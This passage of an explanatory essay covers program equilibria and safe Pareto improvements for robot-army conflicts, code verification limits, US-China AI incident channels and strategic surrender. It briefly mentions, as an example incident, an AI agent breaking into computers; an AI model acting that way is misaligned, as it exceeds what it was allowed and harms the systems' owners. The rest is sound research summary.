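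Tennenholtz also proved more generally that programs like this can sustain any outcome the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to. Some of these outcomes are very lopsided, so the armies would still have to agree on which one to aim for.

Requiring identical programs is also fragile, because an extra space in one of them would restart the shooting. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. Differences in the text then don't matter if the behaviour is the same. But two programs that always simulate each other would never finish, so each must sometimes act without simulating the other.

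### Replacing the battle with a simulation

Two armies able to commit to a deal might still fail to agree on one, because each expects to do better by fighting. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) proposed a way round this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither side worse off. It is *safe* if neither side ends up worse off however the original contest would have gone.

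In one example, two countries want the same desert, which contains oil. If both send armies to claim it, they fight and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The countries let representatives decide whether to send an army.

The countries could agree to leave their armies at home and take 1 each, but a country that expected to get 2 would refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the representatives leave the armies at home but still choose whether to claim the desert. Their governments instruct them to treat a clash of claims as if it were worth −3, the same as a war. The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should choose the same way. But if both claim the desert, there is no war and each country gets 1 instead of −3.

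In the equilibrium where both representatives behave alike, each claims the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. If those clashes no longer lead to war, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The instructions must be public and binding, and each must take effect only if the other country gives the same instruction. Otherwise a country could send its army against a rival that had kept its own at home.

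*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) suggests that two parties about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery, with each side's chance of winning the lottery equal to its chance of winning the war. Robots could settle a battle in a similar way.

In the earlier example of one-on-one duels, armies of 100 and 95 robots each lose about 92 robots on average if they fight to the end. If the winner would gain a hill that each side values at 300 robots, the armies could instead simulate the battle once and let the simulated winner take the hill.

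| | Larger force | Smaller force |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the hill | 64% | 36% |
| Average gain from fighting, in robots | 100 | 16 |
| Average gain from the simulation, in robots | 192 | 108 |

The armies don't have to agree on who would win, as long as both accept that the simulation represents the battle fairly. But the loser of a simulated battle still has all its robots and could attack the hill with them anyway. In a real fight to the end, it would have none left. So the two sides might have to put some robots in a neutral country's custody before running the simulation.

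A side that knows the battle will only be simulated may also demand more, because a clash would do it less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group where DiGiovanni and his co-authors worked, expects parties to join such an arrangement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. It also warns that two AI systems could each lock in a demand for 60% of something before either had verified what the other had done.

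DiGiovanni and colleagues' solution is a program that can renegotiate. It works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and the other program proposes the same improvement, both switch to it. Otherwise the program keeps to its original plan. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each side does at least as well with such a program as without one if it believes, among other things, that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

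*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) describes a version that doesn't require either side to read the other's software. In its example, two countries dispute a sea route opened by melting ice, and each can send its navy or announce its claim peacefully. They first agree what they will do for each pair of choices. Each then writes its choice on paper instead of acting on it, and they reveal the papers at the same time.

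If both write "navy", a lottery decides between war and joint control. The paper gives this lottery a payoff of −5.5 for each side, but its formula gives −4, the payoff if war and joint control are equally likely. Both figures are better than the −10 of certain war, though a serious risk of war remains. In a later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) found that letting the sides pay each other made safe improvements available in many more randomly generated games.

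### Why armies won't show their code

An army would have to know that the program it read was the one inside the enemy's machines. The enemy could show one program and install another, or change the installed program after the inspection. In Tennenholtz's model, a shared computer runs both programs, but two armies at war have no such computer.

Reading the genuine software might not be enough either. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that people can't interpret just by looking at them. Fujimoto and Benz say that methods for reverse-engineering these networks can't yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues acknowledge that precise reading of code is an idealisation.

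Secrecy may be an even bigger obstacle. An army that disclosed its code could reveal when its machines withdraw, which targets they ignore and how to jam them. A simulated battle would need much of the same information, and each side would have a reason to exaggerate its strength, as in ordinary negotiations. Cryptographic methods can let two parties calculate a result without revealing their data to each other, but they can't show that the data are true.

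Promises that the other side can check by watching are more practical. A satellite or drone can show whether robots have left a hill. In their 2025 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest that courts or concern for reputation could enforce such promises. Courts can do little between countries at war, so enforcement would depend mostly on reputation, which matters only to a government that expects to need its enemy's trust again.

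### Crisis channels

Governments that can't inspect each other's software can still warn each other about accidents. American and Chinese officials tried to set up an emergency channel for AI at talks in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

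After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI. The Chinese statement mentioned continued dialogue and said AI must remain under human control. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangement includes no way to enforce or verify it. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were setting up the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

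It is unclear whether the planned US-China channel for AI incidents would cover a clash between military robots. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected it to handle events such as an AI agent breaking into computers or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One said the governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree which ones to tell each other about.

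A separate military channel seems more relevant. American and Chinese defence officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. The Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Beijing suspended an earlier hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, so a channel may close when the two sides most need it.

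A phone call would probably come too late for the battle of 100 against 80, which lasts 11 minutes. It could be more useful after a single robot strayed across a border. Officials could also use these contacts before any crisis to exchange the public keys that a stand-down message would need.

### After the last machine

Destroying the enemy's last machine wins a battle, but the loser may still be able to continue the war. Armies that let a few champions fight for them had the same problem.

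Herodotus describes a battle of around 546 BC in which Sparta and Argos each chose 300 men to fight for a disputed territory while the rest of their armies went home. At nightfall, two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives ran home to announce their victory, while the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Each side claimed to have won. The full armies then fought, and Sparta won after heavy losses on both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a precedent for safe Pareto improvements, but this contest did not prevent a full battle, because the sides disagreed about the result and still had armies to fight over it.

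Counting robots might prevent a dispute over who won, but the loser would still have soldiers, factories and political reasons to fight. A public that has lost only machines may have little desire for revenge, but it may not be tired of the war either.

In *Strategic Surrender* (1958), RAND researcher Paul Kecskemeti argued that a losing state often surrenders while it can still resist, and that it can bargain with this remaining strength because the winner wants to avoid fighting the last battles. Japan still had millions of soldiers when it surrendered in August 1945, and its emperor kept his throne. By this reasoning, a side with 56 robots left can use them to bargain for better terms, but if it fights until it has none, it must bargain with whatever else it has.

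If a government's factories can soon deliver more robots, losing its last one may only pause the fighting. If they can't, the government has to choose between accepting the winner's terms and sending soldiers to fight the winner's remaining machines. Those soldiers would need a way to surrender to the machines.
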